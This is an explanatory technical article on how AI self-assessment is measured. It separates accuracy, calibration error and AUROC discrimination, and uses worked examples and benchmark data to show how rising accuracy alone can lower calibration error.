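# Accuracy, calibration and discrimination in measuring whether AI self-assessment improves with scale

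## What is being measured when a model judges its own ability

An AI model's self-assessment is its estimate of how likely it is to succeed at a task, such as answering a question correctly, writing code that passes its tests, or finishing a long job on the command line. Users want this estimate because models still fail, and wrong answers often read as smoothly as right ones.

The evidence conflicts on whether self-assessment improves as models get larger and newer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters and found that the larger models' probabilities matched their success rates more closely on multiple-choice questions. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked three families of models to predict their success on coding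 tasks. Newer and larger models were generally no better at distinguishing tasks they could do from tasks they couldn't, though Anthropic's Claude models showed a trend of improvement. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that on factual questions most progress has come from models storing more facts, with little gain in awareness of which facts they lack.

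Part of the conflict is over what "better" means. A model may succeed more often, its probabilities may come closer to its success rate, or its confidence may distinguish its successes from its failures more clearly. Succeeding more often changes most of the scores researchers use to track the other two, even though it isn't self-assessment.

### One number and one outcome per task

Each task yields a confidence value between 0 and 1 and a mark for right or wrong, so a study with 1,000 questions produces 1,000 pairs, such as 0.9 and wrong. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that the standard measures need nothing else, and that most current benchmarks could already supply both values. Model makers rarely use these measures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense read the public documents for nine recent models, including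 GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of capability scores but no calibration figures.

A single overall rating can't replace the list. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the example of asking people to rate their memory from 1 to 10 and comparing the rating with their score on a memory test. A large discrepancy might mean that someone dislikes admitting to a bad memory, or that they can't tell when their memory fails, and the rating alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

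The two entries in each pair also have to concern the same thing. For confidence in answers, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, require the confidence and the mark to refer to the same answer to the same question. Predictions about tasks need a slightly different arrangement. For each of 1,140 Python tasks, Barkan and colleagues asked the model in one prompt for its probability of success and had it do the task in a separate prompt.

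### Where the number comes from

The benchmark usually supplies the mark. The confidence value has to come out of the model, and researchers have several ways of getting it.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. If the model writes "80%", that is its stated confidence. This works even when researchers can see only the model's text, but the result depends heavily on the wording of the request. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing under a scoring rule that penalized errors. The rank correlations between formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, where 1 would mean that two formats ranked the questions identically. Of 15,000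 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet the models passed on more than a quarter of those questions when given the choice.

A second source is the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer. Models generate text in small units called tokens, and researchers combine the probabilities of the answer's tokens into one score. These probabilities depend on the text that precedes the answer. Kim and Kang kept each answer, its stated confidence and its mark the same, and changed only the preceding text when computing the token score. In eight of 20 pairings of model and dataset, this change reversed whether the token score or the stated confidence looked better calibrated.

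Kadavath and colleagues introduced a third signal, P(True). The model first proposes an answer. The researchers then show it that answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability it assigns to "True" as its confidence. This is also a token probability, but it applies to the model's judgement of the answer. It therefore avoids a problem with scoring the answer's own words, where equally correct answers such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" split the probability between them. Researchers also use agreement among repeated answers to the same question, and probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input.

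A model can have good token probabilities and poor stated confidence, or the reverse, so these signals are not interchangeable. A finding that self-assessment improves with scale is therefore specific to the signal measured and the way the model was asked for it.

### Before or after the attempt

The timing of a self-assessment matters as much as its source. A model can predict whether it will succeed before it tries a task, or it can give its confidence in an answer that already exists. P(True) measures confidence in an existing answer. To get advance predictions, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know", from the question alone.

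Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, explain why a model's confidence before attempting a problem and its confidence after answering are different quantities. Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem in three of every ten attempts. Before each attempt, the right estimate of its chance of success is 30%. Afterwards, the ideal confidence is near 100% for the three correct solutions and near zero for the seven incorrect ones. An estimate of 30% for each finished solution would mean that the model had not taken the solution itself into account.

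A model can be good at predicting whether it will solve a task but bad at judging whether it has. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) reports a command-line task that the small model Qwen3.5-9B solved in one of 32 attempts. The model had predicted an 18% chance of success, which was too high but correctly implied that it would usually fail. When it later graded the 32 finished attempts, it marked 31 of them as successes.

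Whether the earlier or later estimate is more informative seems to vary with the task. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) recorded both for each question and found that the later one was usually better, most of all in mathematics. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that coding models that had examined a finished code change were slightly worse at separating working changes from broken ones than models that had seen only the task and the existing code, but with 100 tasks the differences were within the noise. *Metacognition about the past and future* (Fleming, Massoni and colleagues, 2016) reviews evidence that in people, too, predictions of success and confidence in past choices appear to draw on different cues.

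A model that reasons at length before replying could solve a short task in that hidden reasoning and then report the result as an advance prediction, so Barkan and colleagues set the reasoning allowance to zero for their single-step tasks. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on P(IK) might learn only how hard questions are in general, rather than anything about its own ability. When they compared two models of similar ability but different training data, each predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's, which suggests that a modest part of the prediction is specific to the model.

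### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of tasks a model gets right, also called its success rate. It takes no notice of confidence.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its success rate. A perfectly calibrated model succeeds on 80% of the tasks to which it assigns an 80% chance of success. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), an average of the gaps between confidence and success rate.

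Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures, whatever its numerical level. Its usual summary is AUROC, the chance that a random success received higher confidence than a random failure. (The Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, responds to both properties at once.)

Two extreme cases show the difference between calibration and discrimination. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a model that gives 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the errors. Fleming and Lau describe the reverse case, in which a person is right 60% of the time and gives 90% to every correct answer and 80% to every wrong one. This person's average confidence is 86%, far too high, but anyone who noticed the pattern could pick out every error, because every answer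 rated at 80% is wrong. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) makes the same point with a smaller gap, using 100% for right answers and 99% for wrong ones.

Each property can change while the others stay the same. For example, accuracy alone changes if a model always reports its average success rate as its confidence, and an upgrade raises that rate from 60% to 90%. The model is perfectly calibrated and has no discrimination both before and after the upgrade.

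Calibration can improve with no change in accuracy and little change in discrimination, as one experiment shows. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex estimate whether finished code changes worked, then repeated the exercise with an instruction to look for bugs. The code changes were the same both times, so accuracy was too. Confidence fell by 0.11 on the changes that worked and by 0.12 on those that didn't. This nearly uniform drop cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30, while AUROC, which measures discrimination, fell only from 0.58 to 0.55.

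Discrimination can also improve by itself. Suppose the model that always gives 70% instead gave 90% to half its answers and 50% to the other half, and 90% and 50% of them were right. Accuracy would still be 70% and calibration still perfect, but the model's confidence would now help separate right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) came fairly close to this in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*. They trained GPT-4.1-mini to report confidence and tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73 while accuracy stayed about the same. Calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.18, but this change was not statistically significant.

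Real confidence scores can behave much like those of the always-70% model. Ghosh and colleagues tested models on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. Stated confidence, after recalibration, had about half the calibration error of agreement among repeated answers, because it stayed close to the average accuracy. But agreement was about twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones.

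### Attempting, deferring and trusting a plan

Different decisions need different properties of self-assessment. The first decision is whether to attempt a task. If a success earns one point, a failure loses λ points and declining earns nothing, a model with probability *p* of success expects *p* − λ(1 − *p*) points from trying. That is positive only when *p* exceeds λ/(1 + λ), the threshold used in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026). With λ = 3, the threshold is 75%. Suppose a model follows Fleming and Lau's pattern, with 90% confidence on tasks it gets right and 80% on tasks it gets wrong. Both levels exceed the threshold, so it attempts everything. If it succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks, it gains 60 points and loses 120. It ends up with a net loss despite perfect discrimination, because this decision compares its stated confidence directly with the threshold.

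Barkan and colleagues saw a milder version when they offered models contracts that paid a dollar for success and charged a dollar for failure. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of their chance of success, but those estimates were too high, which made their choices worse.

When someone else sets the cut-off for deferring, only the model's ranking of its answers matters. A human reviewer with time for 40 answers in every 100 gets the 40 that the model ranks lowest. The 90-and-80 model defers its 40 errors, while the always-70% model gives every answer the same rank. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compares three sizes of one model family and finds that the largest was the best for deferring answers below a confidence threshold, despite its higher calibration error. When discrimination is weak, removing errors also means discarding many correct answers. In a simulation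 by Yona and colleagues, a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 had to discard 52% of its correct answers to bring its error rate down from 25% to 5%.

A user has to decide whether to trust a model's plan before there is any work to inspect. Suvarna and colleagues describe a case in which Qwen3.5-9B and the much stronger GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of completing the same task. GLM-5.2 completed it in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B in none. A user deciding whether to let either model begin, or to call in a stronger one, would have seen the same prediction from both.

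### A better model changes the test

When a model judges its own ability, it predicts its own success, so two models tested on the same benchmark are predicting different events. Two weather forecasters in the same city can be compared more directly because they predict the same rainy days. For a model, the base rate, meaning the proportion of successes in the set on which confidence is scored, is its own accuracy, so the base rate rises as the model improves.

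*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem using two models that both give every answer a confidence of 1.0. If one is right 60% of the time and the other 90%, mean confidence exceeds accuracy by 40 points for the weaker model and 10 for the stronger. The stronger model appears to have a quarter of the calibration error, even though both report the same confidence on every answer.

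Discrimination scores also depend on more than the ability to judge one's own answers. Fleming and Lau note that the same person will appear better at separating right from wrong answers on an easy task than on a hard one. A more capable model also makes different errors. If the obvious ones disappear first, those that remain may be harder to spot, making it harder for the model to separate right from wrong answers than it was for its predecessor.

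In a hypothetical example, Model S and Model L attempt the same 1,000 tasks, and each uses only two levels of confidence.

| Model | Confidence | Tasks | Solved | Failed | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.9 | 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| S | 0.5 | 500 | 200 | 300 | 40% |
| S, all tasks | | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| L | 0.95 | 800 | 730 | 70 | 91.25% |
| L | 0.85 | 200 | 170 | 30 | 85% |
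| L, all tasks | | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |

Model L's stated confidence is closer to the share of tasks it solves. Its 0.85 is exactly right and its 0.95 is 3.75 points too high, whereas both of Model S's levels are ten points too high. But Model S's confidence better separates the tasks it solves from those it fails. The share solved falls from 80% in its high-confidence group to 40% in its low-confidence group, which contains 300 of its 400 failures. For Model L, the share falls only from 91.25% to 85%, and 70 of its 100 failures are in the high-confidence group. However, Model L had far fewer failures to identify. Which model judges its own ability better?

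## How rising accuracy lowers calibration error

By expected calibration error, the better judge of its own ability is Model L. To calculate the ECE, researchers sort a model's answers into groups of similar confidence, which they call bins. Within each bin they take the gap between the mean confidence and the share of right answers, ignoring its direction. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

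ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here N is the total number of answers, n_b is the number in bin *b*, acc_b is the share of those that are right, and conf_b is their mean confidence. Models S and L each use only two levels of confidence, so each has two bins:

- Model S: 0.5 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.40 − 0.50| = 0.10
- Model L: 0.8 × |0.9125 − 0.95| + 0.2 × |0.85 − 0.85| = 0.03

Both ECE values also equal the overconfidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. The gap is 10 points for Model S (70% minus 60%) and 3 points for Model L (93% minus 90%). The two measures agree whenever no bin is underconfident, because the gaps in different bins then can't cancel out. Model L's mean confidence is 23 points higher than Model S's, but its accuracy is 30 points higher, so its ECE is seven points lower.

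### Fixed confidence and rising accuracy

Consider a model that gives every answer the same confidence, *q*, and gets a share *a* of its answers right. All its answers fall into one bin, so

ECE = |*a* − *q*|

In the always-certain models that Yang and colleagues describe, *q* is 1. A model that always gives 90% confidence and is right half the time has an ECE of 0.40. If a later version still always gives 90% confidence but is right 85% of the time, its ECE is 0.05. The later version is more accurate, but its confidence is no more useful for deciding which answers to doubt.

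Much the same arithmetic applies to real models, whose confidence varies. As long as every bin is overconfident, the ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy, so each extra point of accuracy lowers the ECE by one point unless mean confidence also rises.

Mean confidence usually rises a little with accuracy, because models tend to be more confident when they are right. Suppose a new version of Model S solves 660 of the 1,000 tasks instead of 600. As before, it gives a confidence of 0.9 to two thirds of the tasks it solves and a quarter of the tasks it fails, and 0.5 to the rest, so its confidence separates solved tasks from failed ones exactly as well as it did. It now solves 440 of the 525 tasks at 0.9 and 220 of the 475 tasks at 0.5. The gap between confidence and accuracy has shrunk from ten points to about six in the first group and four in the second. The ECE has halved to 0.05 solely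 because the model solves 60 more tasks.

Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. Across 40 comparisons between pairs of models, the correlation between the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE was −0.67.

### Where the effect stops

Rising accuracy can lower calibration error only if the model is miscalibrated to begin with. If a model's confidence matches its success rate at every confidence level, its ECE is zero whether it succeeds on 10% of tasks or 90%. The always-70% model from earlier also has an ECE of zero, despite having no discrimination.

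When a model is underconfident, rising accuracy increases its calibration error. A model that always reports 60% confidence has an ECE of 0.10 at 50% accuracy, zero at 60%, and 0.25 at 85%. It therefore looks worse calibrated after the same gain in accuracy that made the always-90% model look far better calibrated.

Model L's low ECE depends on its higher confidence as well as its higher accuracy. A model with Model L's accuracy of 90% but Model S's mean confidence of 70% would have an ECE of at least 0.20, twice Model S's. The ECE doesn't show whether Model L is more confident than Model S mainly on the tasks it gets right or on all tasks.

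### Hard questions and easy questions

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found it in AI models too. They registered their main analyses in advance and tested 11 models on six sets of questions. Overall, the models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. But on two easy sets, SciQ (science questions) and SAT-EN (reading questions from a US college admission test), ten of the 11 models were underconfident.

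The usual explanation is that difficulty changes accuracy more than it changes confidence. When questions get harder, accuracy drops more than confidence, which leaves the model overconfident. When they get easier, accuracy rises past confidence. Results from two OpenAI models on two benchmarks, LSAT-AR and BoolQ, show how strongly this affects the ECE. GPT-4o answers directly, while o3, a reasoning model, works through a problem at length before it replies. LSAT-AR contains logic puzzles from a US law school admission test, and BoolQ contains true-or-false trivia.

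| Question set | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o mean confidence | GPT-4o ECE | o3 accuracy | o3 mean confidence | o3 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | 36% | 86% | 0.50 | 97% | 82% | 0.15 |
| BoolQ | 85% | 93% | 0.08 | 86% | 83% | 0.04 |
| SAT-EN | 93% | 79% | 0.15 | 98% | 76% | 0.22 |
| SciQ | 97% | 92% | 0.05 | 98% | 83% | 0.15 |

On the LSAT-AR logic puzzles, the two models report nearly the same mean confidence, so they come close to the constant-confidence case. The formula |*a* − *q*| predicts an ECE of 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.15 for o3, which match the values Michael and colleagues measured. Most of o3's advantage on this set comes from solving more of the puzzles. On the two easiest sets, o3 has the higher ECE because its confidence stays near 80% while its accuracy is almost perfect. The choice of question set can therefore reverse the comparison, since o3 looks much better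 calibrated than GPT-4o on LSAT-AR but worse on SciQ.

Difficulty also depends on the model. The same logic puzzles are hard for GPT-4o and easy for o3. As models improve, a fixed benchmark gets easier for them, so their ECE on it tends to fall while they are overconfident and to rise again if their accuracy exceeds their confidence.

Questions in ordinary test sets differ in type as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also built LifeEval, a test that varies the difficulty but keeps the type of question the same. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model estimates their age at death and states its confidence that the estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the actual probability. For the 1-year range, the models' mean confidence was 34.2%, compared with an actual probability of 9.6%. For the 20-year range, mean confidence was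 80.5%, compared with 92.0%.

The size of the effect varied widely between models. Michael and colleagues measured how many points overconfidence rose for each point of added difficulty. A value of 1 would mean that confidence did not respond to difficulty, and Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996. The five reasoning models averaged 0.17. Some of them had probably memorized the life tables, because an automated check found strong evidence of specific table values in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the check found such evidence in only one of 751 answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7, which still scored 0.18, so at least one model adjusted its confidence to difficulty without reciting the tables.

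Accuracy doesn't explain every difference in ECE. On LifeEval, ten of the 11 models had almost the same accuracy, between 53% and 55%, yet their ECEs ranged from 0.025 to 0.267. On another of the sets, HaluEval, the researchers supplied the answers, so every model faced the same mix, with 52% correct. The models only had to say how likely each answer was to be right. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an ECE of 0.08 there, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, gave a mean confidence of 96% and had an ECE of 0.45.

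### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions introduced by Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), is one of the few benchmarks that publish calibration error alongside accuracy for many generations of models. According to Scale Labs' public leaderboard for the benchmark, a proposed question could go forward only if several leading models failed it, or did no better than chance if it was multiple choice. Early models were therefore bound to score badly, and given the hard-easy effect, we would expect them to be severely overconfident.

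Scale Labs reports that the first models it tested had accuracy below 10% and calibration errors above 80%, and it treats this as strong evidence of hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues, however, that calibration error does not measure hallucination. If a model gave every answer with 0% confidence, its calibration error would be zero if all the answers were wrong and 100% if they were all right.

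Calibration error on *Humanity's Last Exam* has fallen as accuracy has risen. GPT-4o had an accuracy of 2.7% and a calibration error of 89%. On an August 2025 copy of Scale AI's leaderboard, the most accurate model had an accuracy of 25.3% and an error of 50%. By late 2026, the most accurate model had an accuracy of 54.8% and an error of 39%.

The leaderboard uses root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more than they do in the ECE. For a model with constant confidence, RMS error still equals |*a* − *q*|. For any other model, it is at least as large as the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. GPT-4o's mean confidence was therefore at most about 92%, the sum of its accuracy and its error. To estimate how much of the fall in calibration error the gain in accuracy would have produced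 by itself, we can compare each later model with an imaginary one that has the same accuracy but 92% confidence in every answer.

The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists several models and their scores as of May 2026. A version from February also lists GPT-5 Pro, and an even older one lists GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview. The last column of the table is 92 minus accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if confidence were always 92% |
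|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 21.6% | 72% | 70% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% | 67% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 56% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 46% |
| Most accurate model, late 2026 | 54.8% | 39% | 37% |

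For five of the nine later models, the imaginary model's calibration error is about the same or lower. These five models have far lower errors than GPT-4o, but higher accuracy is enough to explain the whole difference. The three later OpenAI models and Claude Opus 4.7 have errors 9 to 17 points lower than the imaginary model's, which is only possible because they are less confident. Even for GPT-5.4 Pro, accuracy accounts for most of the improvement. Its error is 51 points lower than GPT-4o's, and the gain in accuracy alone would have lowered it by about 42.

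The more recent step from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.4 Pro looks even less impressive. Accuracy rose by 12.7 points and calibration error fell by 11, slightly less than it would have fallen had confidence stayed the same. The fall in error therefore isn't evidence of better self-assessment. Calling this a failure would be harsh, though, since a model that has learned to answer more questions ought to become more confident.

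Some models seem far more cautious than others. The second most accurate model on the late 2026 leaderboard had an accuracy of 46.5%, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's, and a calibration error of only 20%, so its mean confidence can't have been above 67%.

An even cleaner test is to change the questions and keep the model the same. Many of the benchmark's questions had faults, and in 2025 the research organization FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to its text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports results for Gemini 3 Pro before and after a systematic correction. On the questions that needed revision, the model's accuracy rose 30 points, from 19.0% to 48.9%, and its calibration error fell 29 points, from 74% to 45%. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose by 7.8 points and calibration error fell by 7.

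This matters when tracking calibration error over several years, because benchmarks change. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which created Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) with Scale AI, released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a continually updated edition of the exam. Scale Labs says the update included corrections and replaced some easy questions with harder ones. If corrections raise an overconfident model's accuracy, they lower its calibration error, but harder questions can offset this by reducing accuracy.

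### Bins, sample size and a bias near 50%

Researchers can calculate the ECE for Models S and L without choosing bins, because each model uses only two levels of confidence and has hundreds of tasks at each. Most models use many levels, with few answers at any one of them, so researchers have to choose how wide to make the bins. Michael and colleagues used ten bins of equal width plus one for answers with a confidence of exactly 1. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a study of image classifiers, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) used 100 bins with an equal number of images in each.

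Wide bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose a model answers half the questions with 82% confidence and gets 90% of them right, and answers the other half with 88% confidence and gets 80% right. Its confidence is eight points too low on the first half and eight points too high on the second. If both halves share a bin, mean confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the estimated ECE is zero.

Narrow bins have the opposite problem because each contains fewer answers. If a perfectly calibrated model has ten answers in a bin, each with a 50% chance of being right, exactly five will be right only about a quarter of the time. On average, the share of right answers will differ from 50% by about 12 percentage points through luck alone. The ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so gaps in different bins don't cancel out, and a perfectly calibrated model with bins like this gets an estimated ECE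 of about 0.12. With 100 answers in each bin, the estimate drops to about 0.04.

This upward bias depends on accuracy. If the 100 answers in a bin each have a 95% chance of being right, the average miss is 1.7 points, less than half of what it is at 50%. Minderer and colleagues derive the general result for the squared gap in a bin of *n* answers, which sampling inflates on average by

(1/*n*) × (Var[A] + Var[C] − 2 Cov[C, A])

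A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and C is the confidence. Confidence hardly varies within a narrow bin, so the expression is close to Var[A]/*n*, which equals *a*(1 − *a*)/*n*, where *a* is now the share of answers in the bin that are right. This value is largest at 50% accuracy, where it is 0.25/*n*, and falls to 0.09/*n* at 90%. A model that moves from around 50% accuracy to around 90% therefore loses nearly two thirds of this bias, and its estimated ECE improves for a reason unrelated to its confidence. Below 50%, the bias grows as accuracy rises.

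Small test sets make this a practical concern. After Michael and colleagues removed unusable answers, LSAT-AR had only 86 questions, an average of fewer than eight for each of the 11 bins. A single question changes accuracy by more than a percentage point. The gap between GPT-4o's ECE of 0.50 and o3's 0.15 is far too large to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain the gap between DeepSeek-R1's 0.05 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.01.

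### The dispute over image classifiers

Researchers were debating how size affects calibration before language models became the focus. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) reported that modern networks were poorly calibrated compared with those of a decade earlier. Larger networks tended to be worse calibrated, and calibration deteriorated even as classification error fell. Higher accuracy alone would have lowered an overconfident network's ECE, so for ECE to rise, confidence had to grow faster than accuracy.

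Four years later, Minderer and colleagues studied the same question in 180 image classifiers from 16 families, groups of models that share a design and differ mainly in size or training. The best recent models, including Vision Transformers (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, were highly accurate and well calibrated compared with older ones. Minderer and colleagues concluded that there was no general trend for newer or more accurate networks to be poorly calibrated.

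Their results were consistent with Guo and colleagues' finding about size, however, because the larger models in most families still had slightly higher calibration errors on ordinary test images. In one ViT comparison, the larger model misclassified fewer images than the smaller one (11.8% against 19.4%) but had a higher ECE (0.017 against 0.010). Calibration could therefore improve from older designs to newer ones while worsening from smaller to larger versions of the same design. On images corrupted with, for example, blur or noise, the larger models in most families were better calibrated.

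The number of bins can also determine whether more accurate models look better or worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against classification error for models from one family, BiT. The points fell close to a straight line, but whether it sloped up or down depended on the number of bins. Using more bins increased the upward bias in ECE, especially for the less accurate models, so those models looked worse calibrated with many bins and better calibrated with few. Minderer and colleagues recommend looking at accuracy and calibration together, because the models with the best combinations of the two rarely changed with the binning, even when the ranking by ECE did.

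Much of the remaining confusion came from differences in overall confidence, which they removed with temperature scaling. A classifier produces a raw score for each possible label and converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores by a single number, chosen to fit a held-out set of images. A number above 1 makes every prediction less confident, and a number below 1 makes it more confident. The top label for each image stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

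Before scaling, several families overlapped on a plot of ECE against accuracy. After scaling, they separated, and it became clear that larger models in most families tended to have higher ECEs. Scaling also brought the results for BiT, which uses a type of network called a ResNet, into line with what Guo and colleagues had found for older ResNets. The newest designs remained better calibrated than the old ones, so their advantage didn't come only from a well-chosen average level of confidence.

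Some apparent improvements in calibration also disappeared after temperature scaling. EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, a family of underconfident models, could appear better calibrated as the researchers corrupted the images more heavily, because corruption lowered the models' accuracy towards their low confidence. This is another example of the hard-easy effect. After temperature scaling corrected the underconfidence, the models' calibration error rose with corruption, as it did for every other family.

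Training on more images, by contrast, raised accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one BiT model that had trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images before being adapted to the task. Although the model became more accurate, its ECE barely changed once scaling had corrected the general confidence level, at 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 respectively.

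A similar correction would eliminate the difference in ECE between Models S and L by reducing both to zero. Subtracting ten points from both of Model S's confidence levels gives 0.8 and 0.4, which match its success rates exactly. Lowering Model L's 0.95 to 0.9125 does the same. Neither correction changes which tasks a model is more confident about, so the difference in discrimination remains.

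## What AUROC measures and what can move it

AUROC measures that remaining difference. It is the chance that a random solved task has higher confidence than a random failed one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(c₁ > c₀) + ½ P(c₁ = c₀)

Here c₁ is the confidence on the solved task and c₀ is the confidence on the failed one. A model that gives every task the same confidence has an AUROC of 0.5, and a model that assigns confidence at random averages 0.5. An AUROC of 1 means the model was more confident on every task it solved than on any task it failed. An AUROC below 0.5 means the model tends to be more confident on tasks it fails than on tasks it solves.

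AUROC is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To draw the curve, researchers move a cut-off down through the confidence values and plot the share of successes above it against the share of failures above it. In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, Hanley and McNeil (1982) showed that in medical diagnosis this area equals the chance that a random diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a random healthy one. In self-assessment, it equals the chance that an AI gives higher confidence to a random task it solved than to a random task it failed.

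Model S solved 600 tasks and failed 400, which makes 240,000 pairs. Model L solved 900 and failed 100, which makes 90,000.

| | Model S | Model L |
|---|---|---|
| Solved task has higher confidence | 120,000 | 21,900 |
| Same confidence | 100,000 | 56,200 |
| Failed task has higher confidence | 20,000 | 11,900 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.56 |

Model S is better than Model L at self-assessment when measured by AUROC, but worse when measured by ECE. Model S gives its higher confidence level to 67% of the tasks it solves and 25% of those it fails. For Model L, the shares are 81% and 70%. When a model uses only two confidence levels, its AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between these shares, so Model L's 11-point difference leaves it close to chance.

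### Changes that leave AUROC alone

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. The ten-point correction that brings Model S's ECE to zero therefore leaves its AUROC at 0.71. If Model S reported 0.02 and 0.01 instead, its ECE would be very high but its AUROC would still be 0.71. Any rescaling that preserves the order leaves AUROC unchanged, which is why Kaddour and colleagues could cut GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error substantially while its AUROC hardly moved. The same rescaling must apply to every answer, though. Lowering confidence on algebra questions but not on history questions could change the order, and AUROC with it.

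AUROC also stays the same when accuracy changes, provided that the confidence distributions of successes and failures each stay fixed. Every pair contains one success and one failure, so the number of each doesn't matter. For example, the updated version of Model S that solves 660 tasks has half the ECE it had before, but its AUROC is still 0.71.

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, build this condition into a mathematical model of people taking advice from an AI. They convert confidence to log-odds and assume that right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve, with the same spread and with centres *d* standard deviations apart. Then

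AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Accuracy doesn't appear in the formula, so they can vary it separately from AUROC. They find that a less accurate AI with a higher AUROC sometimes helps a person more than a more accurate AI with a lower one.

The formula supports using AUROC to compare models of different accuracy if the distributions of confidence among successes and failures stay fixed. That is a demanding assumption, because some tasks move from the failures to the successes when a model improves. Both distributions then stay the same only if the change happens to preserve the mix of confidence in each group.

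### A better model fails on different tasks

Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned against relying on this condition when a class contains subclasses whose frequencies change at different rates, or when the class depends causally on the attributes used to predict it. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, replied that these concerns apply mainly to one of two types of domain. Self-assessment seems to belong to that type, because whether a model succeeds depends on features of the task, such as its difficulty, and a better model eliminates some kinds of failure sooner than others.

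Suppose a benchmark has three groups of 100 tasks each. Two models attempt all the tasks, and for each task, each model gives its exact success rate in that task's group as its confidence.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 95% | 50% | 5% | 50% | 0.90 |
| Stronger model | 99% | 95% | 80% | 91% | 0.77 |

The weaker model has 150 successes and 150 failures, which form 22,500 success-failure pairs. The success has the higher confidence in 18,525 pairs, and 3,450 are ties. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (18,525 + 1,725)/22,500 = 0.90. The stronger model has 274 successes and 26 failures, which form 7,124 pairs. The success has the higher confidence in 4,375, and 2,174 are ties, so AUROC is 0.77.

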